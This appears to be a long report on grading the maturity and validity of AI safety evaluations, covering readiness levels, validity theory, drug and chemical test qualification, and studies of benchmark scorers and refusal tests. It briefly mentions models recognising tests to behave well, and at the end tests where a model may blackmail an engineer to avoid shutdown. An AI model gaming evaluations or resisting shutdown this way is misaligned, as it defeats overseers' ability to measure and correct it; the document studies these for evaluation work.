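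Independent review seems to make a difference. In 2007, reviewers of Future Combat Systems lowered the Army's rating for the guidance system of a new munition, and in 2008 they questioned three more ratings. When a field has too few qualified outsiders to form a team, the guide allows people connected with the programme to carry out the assessment, as long as a separate board reviews their methods and conclusions. If the board and the assessors can't agree, the decision-makers should see the evidence on both sides.

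## Theory: what a ranked grade can express and what makes a test valid

GAO's procedure helps a team assign a readiness level carefully. How a manager can use that level depends on what kind of number it is. For a safety evaluation, it also depends on what makes a test valid, which psychologists have debated for decades.

### Levels give order, not distance

Readiness levels are ordinal, meaning that they rank technologies without measuring how far apart they are. Bakke and Haskins point out that a level marks a technical milestone and isn't a unit of measurement like the metre. Level 6 is further along than level 5, but the definitions don't make the step from 5 to 6 the same size as the step from 2 to 3. GAO accepts this in its guide's appendix on manufacturing readiness levels, a ten-step scale for how close a factory is to making a product. It calls the numbers "unimportant" and treats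 them as convenient names for steps on a "non-linear ordinal scale".

If only the order of the grades carries information, any other labels in the same order would work equally well, which is a problem for averaging. Suppose a company has two evaluation suites, each with a hacking test and a biology test, and assessors have graded all four tests from 1 to 9. The labels are then changed so that level 3 becomes 1, level 8 becomes 6 and level 5 stays 5.

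| | Original levels | Mean | New labels | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suite A | 8, 3 | 5.5 | 6, 1 | 3.5 |
| Suite B | 5, 5 | 5 | 5, 5 | 5 |

Suite A scores half a level higher than the other suite under the original labels and one and a half levels lower under the new ones. The tests, what is known about them, and the order of the levels have not changed. (The unused levels can take any labels that keep the order, so 4 could become 3 and 9 could become 7.) The ranking of the two suites therefore came from the labels.

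Some comparisons stay the same after relabelling. Under both sets of labels, suite B's lowest test ranks above suite A's lowest, and suite A's highest test ranks above suite B's highest. The number of tests that have reached a given level doesn't change either. And if one suite were at least as high as the other on both tests, and higher on one, its mean would be higher under any labels. The average is therefore reliable when there is no trade-off between the suites, but in that case the levels already show which suite is higher.

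Schools routinely average ordinal grades, which is defensible if someone can justify the distances between grades. For example, a company might learn from experience that tests at level 3 give the wrong answer 40% of the time, tests at level 5 15% of the time, and tests at level 8 5% of the time. With those invented figures, the average error rate is 22.5% for suite A and 15% for suite B, and both averages are meaningful. But they depend entirely on the error rates, which nobody has measured for safety evaluations. Even an average based on measured rates would be of limited use to someone worried about biology, because an excellent hacking test does nothing to correct a poor biology test.

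### The system readiness level

Systems engineers met this problem when they tried to address users' main complaint about readiness levels, that they neglect integration. The usual example is NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, which was lost partly because two technologies that engineers had evaluated independently used different units, one metric and the other English.

Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues (2009), in *A Systems Approach to Expanding the Technology Readiness Level within Defense Acquisition*, therefore graded the connections too. Their integration readiness level (IRL) runs from 1, where engineers have identified an interface between two technologies, to 9, where the connection has worked on real missions. They then combined the TRLs and IRLs into a single system readiness level (SRL) between 0 and 1. The calculation has four steps:

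1. Divide every TRL and IRL by 9.
2. For each component, multiply the TRL of every component it connects to by the IRL of the connection, and add up the results. The component's own TRL goes into the sum in full.
3. Divide the sum by the number of terms in it. This gives the component's own score.
4. Average the scores of all the components.

In symbols, where nᵢ is the number of terms for component i and n is the number of components:

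SRLᵢ = (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ IRLᵢⱼ × TRLⱼ  and  SRL = (1/n) Σᵢ SRLᵢ

For a system with two components, the formula reduces to (1 + r)(t₁ + t₂)/4, where t₁ and t₂ are the TRLs and r is the IRL, each divided by 9. For a given IRL, the SRL depends only on the sum of the two TRLs, so a high TRL can offset a low one, as in any average. If the connection is fully mature (r = 1), components at TRLs 8 and 3 give an SRL of 0.61, which is higher than the 0.56 for two components at TRL 5.

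Sauser and colleagues assign scores from 0.60 to 0.79 to full system development and scores from 0.40 to 0.59 to the earlier phase of technology development. The system with a component still at the proof-of-concept stage therefore ranks a phase ahead. Under the new labels from the table of suites, its score falls to 0.39, which moves it back two phases, to the one where a system's basic concept still needs refining. The formula allows a fully mature connection to a component at level 3, although such a connection is unrealistic.

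Sauser and colleagues illustrate the method with a 20-technology system for Navy surface ships, using made-up readiness levels. The overall SRL is 0.76. One technology is at TRL 9 but has two connections at only IRL 5, and its score is 0.58. They present revealing such gaps as the method's main benefit, because a manager who looked only at TRLs would have thought that technology was finished.

The warning to the manager is sensible, but the score combines the state of the connections with the maturity of the technologies. To produce these figures, the two neighbouring technologies must both be at TRL 6. Even with perfect connections, the mature technology would score only 0.78, because its neighbours' immaturity lowers its score. A manager can't tell from the 0.58 how much of the problem lies in the connections.

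The grades for components and connections also overlap. Sauser and colleagues write that a technology must be integrated into the system before it can reach TRL 9, so it is hard to see how a TRL 9 technology could have connections at IRL 5. The technology may have reached TRL 9 in another system, but under Mankins's rule that a level does not carry over to a new use, it would lose that grade. Jimenez and Mavris (2014), in *Characterization of Technology Integration Based on Technology Readiness Levels*, argue that integration is part of technology readiness and should be included in the description of each TRL rather than given its own scale. Olechowski and colleagues report that Jimenez and Mavris also object to the SRL's averaging, to its treatment of TRLs and IRLs as independent, and to the assumption that one integration scale fits every kind of connection.

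The harshest critic is Edouard Kujawski, a systems engineer then at the Naval Postgraduate School. His paper *The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index* (2010) gives an example with three components. The first is at TRL 9 and the other two are at TRL 6. The first and second are connected at IRL 1, the second and third are connected at IRL 7, and the first and third are not connected. The SRL is 0.52.

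Adding a perfect connection between the first and third components raises the SRL to 0.58, although the connection at IRL 1 is as bad as before. The third component's score rises from 0.59 to 0.73, which is higher than its own normalized TRL (6/9, or 0.67). *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level* (Kujawski, 2013) calls matrix operations on ordinal levels "meaningless" and the result potentially misleading.

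Sauser and colleagues conceded part of this in 2009. They compare the SRL to a student's grade point average, which also gives numbers to ordinal grades. They say that nobody should compare the SRLs of different systems, and they warn against judging a system by its overall score alone. But their table of procurement phases applies the same cut-offs to every system, which comes close to the comparison they rule out. They advised organisations to adapt the cut-offs, which they were still testing.

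Sauser told Kujawski by email that the SRL was working well for customers as a management tool. That may be true, because listing connections and asking how mature each one is would help most projects, even if nobody multiplied the answers together. John Deere's engineers told Olechowski and colleagues that they had tried the SRL and given it up, with one explaining, "We started working on the math and it didn't work."

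Despite the criticism, the Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023) and GAO's guide still include the index. GAO's guide does so a few pages after stating that manufacturing levels are ordinal and their numbers unimportant. Both documents also define each of nine system levels in words. Popovich, a spacecraft engineer who has built software to calculate SRLs, notes in the presentation *The TRA Tool* (2025) that these definitions don't always match the mathematics.

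### What minimums and gates cost

Designers can avoid averages by grading a system at its lowest level or by using gates, which are separate minimum requirements that the system has to meet. Both still work if the levels are relabelled, as long as the thresholds get the new labels too. Kujawski suggests reporting the lowest TRL and the lowest IRL side by side. For the example with three components, that gives (6, 1), and any manager would see the 1 as a warning. The alternative is a small table of how many components and connections are at each level, which requires only counting.

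However, taking the minimum loses a lot of information. A suite with tests at levels 8 and 3 gets the same grade as one with both tests at 3, and a team can't raise the grade by improving anything except its worst test. Sauser and colleagues rejected the minimum partly because it hides which technologies are ahead of schedule and have funding that could be moved to the others.

Grading an instrument by its weakest part also magnifies grading errors. Suppose an instrument has four parts that are all truly at level 6, and assessors grade each one too low 20% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that the whole instrument is graded below 6 is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. With ten parts it is 89%. A thorough assessment that examines more parts will therefore tend to produce a lower grade than a superficial one, which gives managers a reason to have fewer parts assessed.

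Taking the lowest of several levels also assumes, less obviously, that a level 5 for one part is equivalent to a level 5 for another. It isn't clear that a scorer at level 5 is as ready as a set of tasks at level 5, or what that would mean. Setting a separate gate for each part avoids this assumption, as NASA did when it required more of engines than of electronics, but then someone has to justify every threshold.

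Gates also affect what people scrutinise and what levels they report. The Department of Defense requires TRL 6 before a major programme starts full development and TRL 7 before it enters production. In Popovich's experience, anything at level 6 or above generally escapes scrutiny. Engineers have many ways to claim that they have reached level 6, such as counting an earlier product as the prototype or adjusting what "relevant environment" means. A team that wants money for further development may instead report a level that is too low.

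These drawbacks are often acceptable. If a company wants to release a model without safeguards, a single bad test of a serious danger should be enough to stop the release. Using the lowest grade would stop it, while using an average might not. But the lowest grade is only useful if the grades themselves are good, and for an evaluation the most important grades concern validity.

### Validity as an argument about use

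The dominant account of validity comes from educational testing. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, argued in 1989 that validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from test scores and the actions they take because of them, not of the test itself. It depends on how well evidence and theory support both the conclusions and the actions.

Messick identified two main ways a score can go wrong. A test can leave out part of the construct, as a written biology exam leaves out the skill of handling cells. Or something outside the construct can affect the score, like the variable name that revealed the answer in OpenAI's protein test. Messick also thought testers should examine the consequences of using a test. If a refusal benchmark leads developers to train models that refuse to answer nurses' questions about overdoses, that matters when deciding whether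 to keep using the benchmark.

Michael Kane turned this into a working method. The tester writes out each step from the raw answers to the decision, then looks for evidence on each one. Kane's method fits OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench well. Astra beat that test's indicative threshold by 12 points.

- Scoring: the grader marked the answers as a competent biologist would have.
- Generalisation: Astra would do about as well on other questions of the same kind. If the 156 questions were independent, the usual 95% margin of error would be about 8 points. But they come from only 52 procedures. In the worst case, where all the answers about one procedure are right or wrong together, the margin is about 14 points, which is more than Astra's lead.
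- Extrapolation: a model that can diagnose failed experiments on paper can also help a novice at the bench.
- Decision: help of that kind is enough to justify a High rating and the safeguards that come with it.

The argument fails if any step fails, so strong evidence for one step can't make up for missing evidence for another. OpenAI could double the number of questions, for example, without learning anything more about novices.

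Under Kane's approach, a grade for the instrument alone can cover the scoring and most of the generalisation. The other two steps depend on what the company wants to conclude. If it wants to know whether Astra is better at written troubleshooting than its predecessor, it doesn't need to extrapolate to novices. A claim that a benchmark is valid is therefore incomplete without a stated use, and a single grade for all uses would have to leave out the steps that deployment decisions mostly depend on.

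### Validity as cause and effect

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) sets out a much simpler view. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores, regardless of how anyone uses those scores. A mercury thermometer is valid for measuring temperature because temperature exists and heat makes mercury expand.

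Borsboom and colleagues criticize other theorists for relying too much on correlation, and AI benchmarks show why that matters. Larger models tend to be better at nearly everything, so a general knowledge quiz would probably rank them in much the same order as a good hacking test. A company could therefore report a high correlation between quiz scores and hacking skill. But if it trained a model hard on hacking alone, the quiz score would hardly move, because hacking skill never produced it. The quiz would then fail to detect the change the company was worried about.

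The requirement that the attribute exist is also harder to meet than it sounds. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, apply it to HELM Safety, a suite of five benchmarks that reports one overall score. They ask whether there is a single tendency to refuse harmful requests, and whether that tendency produces the scores on HarmBench, one of the five. Their statistical tests suggest that several attributes are involved. If so, the HarmBench score blends them, and two models could get the same score although one helps with cyberattacks and the other reproduces copyrighted books.

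Stewart and colleagues accept that a blend can be good enough for a rough overall ranking. But it can't support the claim that one model is safer in a particular respect, and safety decisions often depend on such claims.

Critics of the causal view object that causes are hard to establish. Few testers could prove that bench know-how, and not something correlated with it, produces the answers to a troubleshooting quiz. Defenders can reply that this makes validity harder to check but doesn't change what it is. Researchers can also make progress on the problem, for example by training a model on one narrow skill and seeing which scores change.

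This theory fits better with a permanent grade. Whether a test measures hacking skill shouldn't depend on who is asking, so an outside body could in principle settle the question once and publish the answer. But the answer wouldn't look much like a readiness level, because the attribute either causes the differences in scores or it doesn't, and it is hard to see what nine levels between those two would represent.

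A valid test can also be useless for a particular job. A thermometer marked only in steps of ten degrees measures temperature, but a doctor couldn't use it to detect a fever. Similarly, a saturated benchmark may have measured refusal well among older models but be unable to distinguish between this year's models.

The causal link can also break even if the test stays the same. Suppose refusal scores depended on a real tendency to refuse in every model up to last year, but a new model behaves well because it recognises the test. Its score depends partly on its ability to spot tests, so the benchmark is not valid for that model in Borsboom's sense. A grade based on the causal theory would therefore still need a list of the models it covers.

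The two theories define "valid" differently, but someone approving a release needs answers to both of their questions. It is better to start with Borsboom's, because no argument about how a score is used can make up for the score responding to the wrong thing. Most of the remaining validation work is in Kane's last two steps.

### How drug regulators approve a test

Regulators of medicines and chemicals have to approve tests that many companies will use for years, so they can't leave the intended use vague. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a programme for qualifying "drug development tools", such as biological markers and patient questionnaires. Congress gave the programme a statutory basis in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA qualifies each tool only for a stated context of use, and within that context drug companies can rely on it without defending it again for every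 new drug.

In 2016, for example, the FDA qualified total kidney volume for trials in a form of inherited polycystic kidney disease, in which cysts make the kidneys swell. A company may use the measurement, together with a patient's age and current kidney function, to pick patients who are likely to get worse soon. That makes a trial more efficient because more participants could benefit from the drug.

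The qualification doesn't cover using the same measurement to show that the drug works. For that, a company needs evidence that slowing kidney growth protects kidney function, which doesn't follow from the fact that people with large kidneys tend to get worse. The scan and the number are the same in both cases, but the conclusion is different, and the FDA wants separate evidence for it, much as Messick and Kane would.

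### A toxicity test with its numbers

The OECD publishes chemical-testing guidelines that regulators in its member countries accept. In its 2005 guidance on validation, it asks for evidence that a test is reliable, both within and between laboratories, and relevant for a defined purpose. A relevant test has a meaningful connection to the harm in question and predicts it well enough to be useful. The OECD also asks for the test's domain of applicability, the range of chemicals for which the results hold.

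The direct peptide reactivity assay, in the OECD's Test Guideline 442C, helps identify sensitisers, which are chemicals that cause skin allergies. Sensitisers usually start by binding to proteins in the skin. Laboratory staff mix a test chemical with two short protein fragments, leave the mixtures for about a day, and measure how much of each fragment has disappeared. The result is positive if the average loss is above 6.38%.

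The guideline reports reproducibility of about 85% within a laboratory and 80% between laboratories. To assess relevance, it compares the assay's results for 157 chemicals with those of an older test on mice.

| | Sensitiser in mice | Not a sensitiser in mice |
|---|---|---|
| Assay positive | 88 | 11 |
| Assay negative | 21 | 37 |

The assay caught 88 of the 109 sensitisers (81%) and cleared 37 of the 48 other chemicals (77%), so it was right about 80% of the time overall. Of its 99 positive results, 88 were correct (89%), but only 37 of its 58 negative results were (64%), which means that more than a third of the chemicals it cleared were sensitisers.

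The proportions also depend on how many of the tested chemicals are sensitisers. About 69% of the 157 chemicals were. Suppose a company screens 1,000 new chemicals, of which 20% are sensitisers, and the assay identifies sensitisers and non-sensitisers as accurately as before. A positive would then be right only 47% of the time and a negative 94% of the time. Positives were more reliable than negatives among the 157 chemicals, but they would be less reliable than negatives in this screening.

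Metal compounds fall outside the assay's domain because they react with proteins in a different way. The assay can also miss chemicals that cause allergies only after the body has transformed them, because a test tube has no metabolism. The OECD therefore doesn't let a company declare a chemical safe based on a negative result in this assay alone. A 2021 guideline lets regulators accept a conclusion, within limits, when two out of three tests agree. Each test covers a different stage of the allergic reaction.

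This assay would deserve a very high level on most readiness scales because it has a published procedure, known error rates and years of routine use in many laboratories. That level would be accurate, but a toxicologist who knew only the level could still make a serious mistake with a negative result. The guideline prevents this by specifying what a negative result may be used for. A company with a reassuring score on a hacking evaluation is in much the same position as the toxicologist, except that it usually has no table of right and wrong answers to consult.

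The main obstacle to copying these procedures is that nobody has a comparable table of AI models whose real ability to help a novice build a weapon is known. The OECD could compare against results from mice, although mice are an imperfect guide to human allergies. Another obstacle is that qualifying a drug development tool often takes years, and by then most of the AI models that an evaluation had covered would be obsolete.

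Stating a test's intended use takes almost no effort, though, and some AI researchers have begun to do it. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) presents an 18-item benchmark that tests whether a model can tell an instruction from text that merely quotes one. Reynolds intends it for diagnosing faults in test items, scoring rules and particular models. He rules out using it to certify a model for deployment, rank vendors or calculate a general safety score, and says each of those uses would need its own evidence.

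Reynolds also separates four claims that a single pass or fail combines: what the right answer to an item is, how the model behaves, whether the scorer judges that behaviour correctly, and which category the item belongs to. A new version of the model requires new evidence about behaviour but may not affect the evidence about right answers. A change to the scoring model's instructions can make the old checks on the scorer obsolete without changing how the tested model behaves. If assessors recorded the evidence for each claim separately, they would know which part of a grade to renew after an update instead of having to trust or discard all of it.

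## Measurement experiments on safety benchmarks

Since late 2025, several groups have studied how well real benchmarks work as measurements. Some read hundreds of papers to find out what benchmark designers had checked, and others ran experiments to see what changes a score. The experiments mostly concern refusal, bias and similar tendencies, so they apply less directly to capability tests such as OpenAI's biology questions.

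### What benchmark designers check

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, most of them tests of capability. About 78% of the papers defined what they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of concepts with no agreed meaning, such as harmlessness. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and some of those offered only an argument that the design captured what users want. Only 16% used error margins or statistical tests to compare models.

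The percentages are approximate. When a second expert read 46 of the papers, the two readers' agreement averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is a concern for anyone who plans to grade benchmarks, because most of the reviewers' questions were probably easier than deciding whether a benchmark has "high validity", as an assessor must at level 6 of Kwa's scale.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 38% based their definitions or proxies on an established framework, regulation or standard. About 68% relied on isolated single-turn tests, in which the model gets one message and gives one reply. However, a person who wants dangerous help can rephrase a request or spread it over a long conversation. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative, and conclude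 that current benchmarks are an inadequate basis for claiming that a deployment is safe.

They also found that 79% of the benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on pass rates, which leave out how often a situation comes up. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of the self-harm requests in one benchmark and 95.1% of the requests for hateful content. The two scores look much alike. But in a collection of real conversations, hateful requests were nearly three times as common, so Yu and colleagues estimate that about 1 in 100,000 queries would be a self-harm request that the model answers, against 7 in 100,000 for hate. (This assumes that real requests are as easy to refuse as the ones in the benchmark.)

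Popularity is a poor substitute for these checks. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 39% of the 31 safety benchmarks it tested had code that ran without changes. The most-cited benchmarks tended to have well-known authors and code that ran, but not better-written code. If each laboratory has to repair a benchmark before using it, they may end up running slightly different tests under the same name.

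Working code, clear documentation and results from many models are the easiest parts of *Benchmark Readiness Level* for an assessor to confirm. They are useful because nobody can investigate a test that doesn't run, but the experiments show that a benchmark with all three can still have a lot wrong with it.

### Swapping the scorers

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied five public benchmarks that test whether a model will help with harmful requests. All five draw their harm categories from the usage policies of major AI companies, so one might expect them to agree. Each consists of a set of prompts and a scorer. The researchers paired every prompt set with every scorer and ran the 25 combinations on 13 open models. Four were standard chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three were versions modified to remove refusals, and six were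 versions trained further, for example for finance or medicine.

Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers scored that same answer. Any difference between the scorers' results on a prompt set therefore comes from the scoring.

| Scorer | What it counts as unsafe | Average with its own prompts | Unsafe rate with the ForbiddenQuestions prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Some level of answer | 0.974 | 0.974 |
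| StrongREJECT | An answer that is specific and convincing | 0.211 | About 0.45 |
| HarmEval | A response that raises an ethical concern | 0.568 | About 0.35 |
| HEx-PHI | Help that breaks a usage policy (4 or 5 on a scale of 1 to 5) | 2.508 on the 1–5 scale | About 0.29 |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 0.201 | About 0.12 |

The last column covers a single set of responses. If a company released a model only when fewer than 25% of its responses were unsafe, an average model from this experiment would pass with JailbreakBench's scorer and fail with the other four.

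Most of these scorers measure different things, so they are not simply wrong. A company that wants to know whether its model gives out usable instructions should prefer a strict scorer that looks for harmful details. A broader scorer is better for checking whether the model engages with subjects it should avoid. The exception is the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which rated nearly everything unsafe regardless of the prompts, so it could hardly distinguish a cautious model from one whose refusals had been removed. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out of their comparisons between models.

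They then measured how much a model's unsafe rate varied when they changed either the scorer or the prompt set and kept the other fixed. The median standard deviation was 0.155 across scorers and 0.099 across prompt sets. These figures appear to exclude the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which would have made the scorer figure much larger.

The researchers reasonably call this comparison suggestive. Scorers mattered more than prompts for only 8 of the 13 models, and the result is right at the usual 5% significance level. Some of the models are also modified versions of others, so they are not 13 independent cases. Because the benchmarks share a source for their categories, their prompts probably differ less than those of five unrelated benchmarks would. The evidence that the scorer has a large effect is much stronger than the evidence that its effect is larger than that of the prompts.

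JailbreakBench's scorer varied least as the prompts changed (an average standard deviation of 0.056), and StrongREJECT's varied most (0.142). Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute the difference to strict thresholds and explicit rubrics. They may be right, but a scorer that rarely calls anything unsafe also has less room to vary. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which called nearly everything unsafe, was also steady enough to rate well on consistency alone, but it was useless for comparing models.

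The scorers disagreed much less about responses to StrongREJECT's prompts, which ask for specific facts that somebody can check, than about responses to HarmEval's, which its designers had filtered for toxic language. They disagreed most about borderline responses, for example to prompts that ask how people could use surveillance cameras to obtain private information. Some scorers penalise any substantial explanation, while others penalise only step-by-step help. They also differ on how to treat a refusal that goes on to explain the subject.

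A benchmark's grade therefore has to specify the scorer as well as the prompts. Otherwise two laboratories could use the same prompts, quote the same grade and report unsafe rates 85 percentage points apart. Changing the scorer can also change how models rank. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a case in which a different judge reversed which of two models looked less safe.

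In the crossed experiment, the rankings of the best and worst models mostly held. Gemma 2 always ranked among the three safest, and two of the models without refusals always ranked among the four least safe. But one finance model moved across nine of the 13 positions depending on the combination. These benchmarks may be good enough to identify a model that will help with almost any request, but a poor way to choose between two ordinary models.

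Many designers don't report checking a scorer against a second judge, though this is an obvious precaution. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. Caban hand-picked the papers to cover known problems, so the share among all evaluations may differ. For scores used to decide on deployment, Caban proposes a minimum agreement of 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

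### Whether benchmarks agree about the same harm

Two benchmarks can use different scorers and still rank models in the same order. Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested this separately for ten kinds of harm, using a method that the psychologists Campbell and Fiske published in 1959.

For example, two benchmarks each rank the 13 models by how readily they help with fraud, using different prompts. If both measure willingness to help with fraud, their rankings should be similar, which is called convergent evidence. The researchers then compare the fraud ranking with rankings for other harms, such as privacy, within the same benchmark. Those should be less similar than the two fraud rankings are to each other, which is called discriminant evidence. If they are more similar, the ranking depends more on the benchmark than on the harm it was supposed to test.

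The table gives the average correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

| Harm | Same harm, different benchmark | Different harm, same benchmark | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 | Yes |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 | Yes |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 | Yes |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 | Yes |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 | No |
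| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 | No |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 | No |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 | No |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 | No |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 | No |

Four of the ten harms pass, but three of them pass by less than 0.01, and a slightly different group of models could easily change whether they pass. Illegal activity and malware barely differ from the harms that pass. The gap between these harms and the bottom three is much more informative. Two benchmarks meant to test privacy hardly agree on which models are safer.

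Narrowly failing is also weaker evidence against a benchmark than it seems. A model that refuses to help with fraud usually also refuses to help with malware, because companies train models to refuse many things at once, so even perfect tests of the two would rank models similarly. Including models modified to stop refusing probably raised the correlations further, since those models do badly on nearly every safety test.

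Khan and Hadfield-Menell suggest that benchmarks agree better on concrete harms because it is easier to specify what counts as helping with them, while privacy and political campaigning depend more on context. Their analysis is exploratory. They matched harms by label, so two benchmarks might both have a "privacy" category but define it differently, and they didn't test hacking or biological weapons as separate risks. Still, their analysis is evidence against giving a whole benchmark one validity grade. A company could use results from two of these benchmarks to defend a claim about fraud, but not one about privacy.

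*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, reached similar conclusions. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks, then dropped eight because of saturation or formatting problems. Capability benchmarks with the same label mostly agreed, but safety benchmarks often did not. The researchers warn that this disagreement doesn't prove the safety benchmarks are badly made, because a broad concept such as bias may consist of several things that needn't be correlated.

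They also found that BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, seems to measure something other than bias. It gives a model short passages and questions designed to reveal prejudice. One passage mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might pick John, but so might one that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with their scores on reasoning benchmarks than with their scores on other bias benchmarks. Yet this accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model, so an improvement may just mean that the new model reasons better.

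OR-Bench, which tests over-refusal (the tendency to refuse harmless requests), did much better. Its rankings correlated far more strongly with those of other over-refusal benchmarks than with those of tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. This is good evidence that OR-Bench doesn't mainly measure general capability, but weaker evidence that over-refusal is a separate attribute. Models that score well on refusing harmful requests tend to score badly on over-refusal, so both kinds of test may partly measure a general willingness to refuse. Desai and colleagues have published their data, so designers of new benchmarks can run them on some of the same models and repeat these checks with fairly little effort.

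### The format of the question

Benchmarks agree partly for reasons unrelated to what they are meant to measure. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and found that sharing a format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did. One multiple-choice refusal test ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with written answers.

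Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured the effect of format on individual questions. Replacing the answer options with a free response raised measured safety by 4.8 percentage points on BBQ and by 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A threshold set for one version of a test therefore doesn't carry over to the other. The gaps don't show that models become safer without answer options, because the scoring also had to change, from reading off the chosen option to asking a model to judge the answer.

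Developers also build software around a model so that it can work in several steps or divide a task among copies of itself. Gringras tested three such arrangements, called scaffolds, on six leading models. On average, two of them changed measured safety by less than two points. The third, which splits a task into pieces and combines the answers, reduced it by 7.3 points. One reason is that splitting the task often removed the answer options, so most of the copies took a free-response test, which the evaluator had not planned.

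The average hides large differences between models. On the sycophancy test, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A company therefore can't correct for the effect by subtracting a standard amount from every score, and has to test a model in the scaffold it plans to release it with. A grade given to a benchmark based on tests of models without scaffolds would be a poor guide to the result.

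Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single safety score combining the four benchmarks in the main study. The estimate was 0.251 out of 1, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, so the score could be anywhere from completely unreliable to very reliable. This is too uncertain either to reject the combined score or to justify a company using it to make a release decision.

### Whether HarmBench measures one attribute

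Combined scores can also blend several attributes, as Stewart and colleagues concluded about HarmBench. Four of the five benchmarks in HELM Safety could plausibly measure what the researchers call harmful refusal, a tendency to refuse harmful requests. But on three of the four, almost every model passed almost every item, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%. Only HarmBench, with an average of 67%, separated the models well enough to analyse.

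Saturation of this kind is common. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) describes a study in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks were highly saturated. The share was 54.5% for benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% for those less than two years old, so age alone is a poor guide to when a grade should expire. Checking whether the latest models' scores are close together would be safer.

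For HarmBench, Stewart and colleagues had results for 81 models on 398 items, which they analysed with item response theory, a standard method in educational testing. It separates how hard a question is from how able the test-taker is. In its common form, the chance that a model passes an item is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, in this case its tendency to refuse, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. If its ability is one unit above the difficulty, its chance rises to 73% when a is 1, and to 88% when a is 2.

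If harmful refusal is one attribute, a single θ for each model should be enough to predict its results, but if HarmBench mixes several attributes, each model needs several θs. Adding more numbers always makes it easier to fit data already seen, so for each of five random splits, the researchers fitted each version to 80% of the results and used it to predict the other 20%.

Their measure of error, log-loss, can be converted into the typical probability that a version gave to what actually happened.

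| Version | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One attribute, common form | 0.470 | 63% |
| One attribute, best form | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three attributes, by type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven attributes, by subject of the harm | 0.255 | 77% |

In every split, three attributes predicted better than one. The three correspond to direct harmful requests, requests within a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Seven attributes did hardly any better than three, so the data are stronger evidence against a single attribute than for any particular larger number.

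The single attribute was still quite useful. Giving every model a 67% chance on every item would yield a typical probability of 53%, and one attribute achieves most of the improvement over that baseline, which may be enough for a rough ranking.

Most of the trouble seems to come from the copyright items. Whether a model reproduces a passage from a book depends largely on whether it memorised the passage in training, which has little to do with how it responds to a request for help with a cyberattack. When Stewart and colleagues removed these items, a version with separate attributes for direct and contextual requests still beat a single attribute in every split, but only narrowly (log-loss of 0.278 against 0.293). Just reporting copyright separately would therefore be a considerable improvement.

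They also compared models from OpenAI and Anthropic that had the same estimated tendency to refuse. If that tendency were all that mattered, the developer's name shouldn't help predict which models pass an item, but it did for 13 of the 398 items. When they matched models separately within each type of request, only one such item remained. The combined score had probably made some differences in subject matter look like differences between companies, although real differences between the companies may exist too.

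The researchers acknowledge the audit's limits. The 81 models are not a random sample, and models from the same company resemble each other. They counted a response as a pass only if both of HELM's language-model judges gave it a perfect score. They didn't repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original scorer, and the crossed experiment gives good reason to think a different scorer could change the pattern. They also didn't test whether a tendency to refuse causes the scores, which is the other half of Borsboom's requirement, because the single-attribute reading had already failed.

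The result shows a difficulty with Kwa's definition of BRL 6, which requires a benchmark to cover every part of a capability. HarmBench's average is hard to interpret because the benchmark covers seven subjects and three types of request. A narrower benchmark might produce a clearer score but miss dangers. It would be better to keep the breadth and publish a score for each part, though each part would then need its own grade.

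### Training on cases like the test

A valid test can also stop working because of how developers train the next model. Anthropic has documented an example with its agentic misalignment tests. In these tests, a model acts on its own in a fictional company and can do something seriously unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

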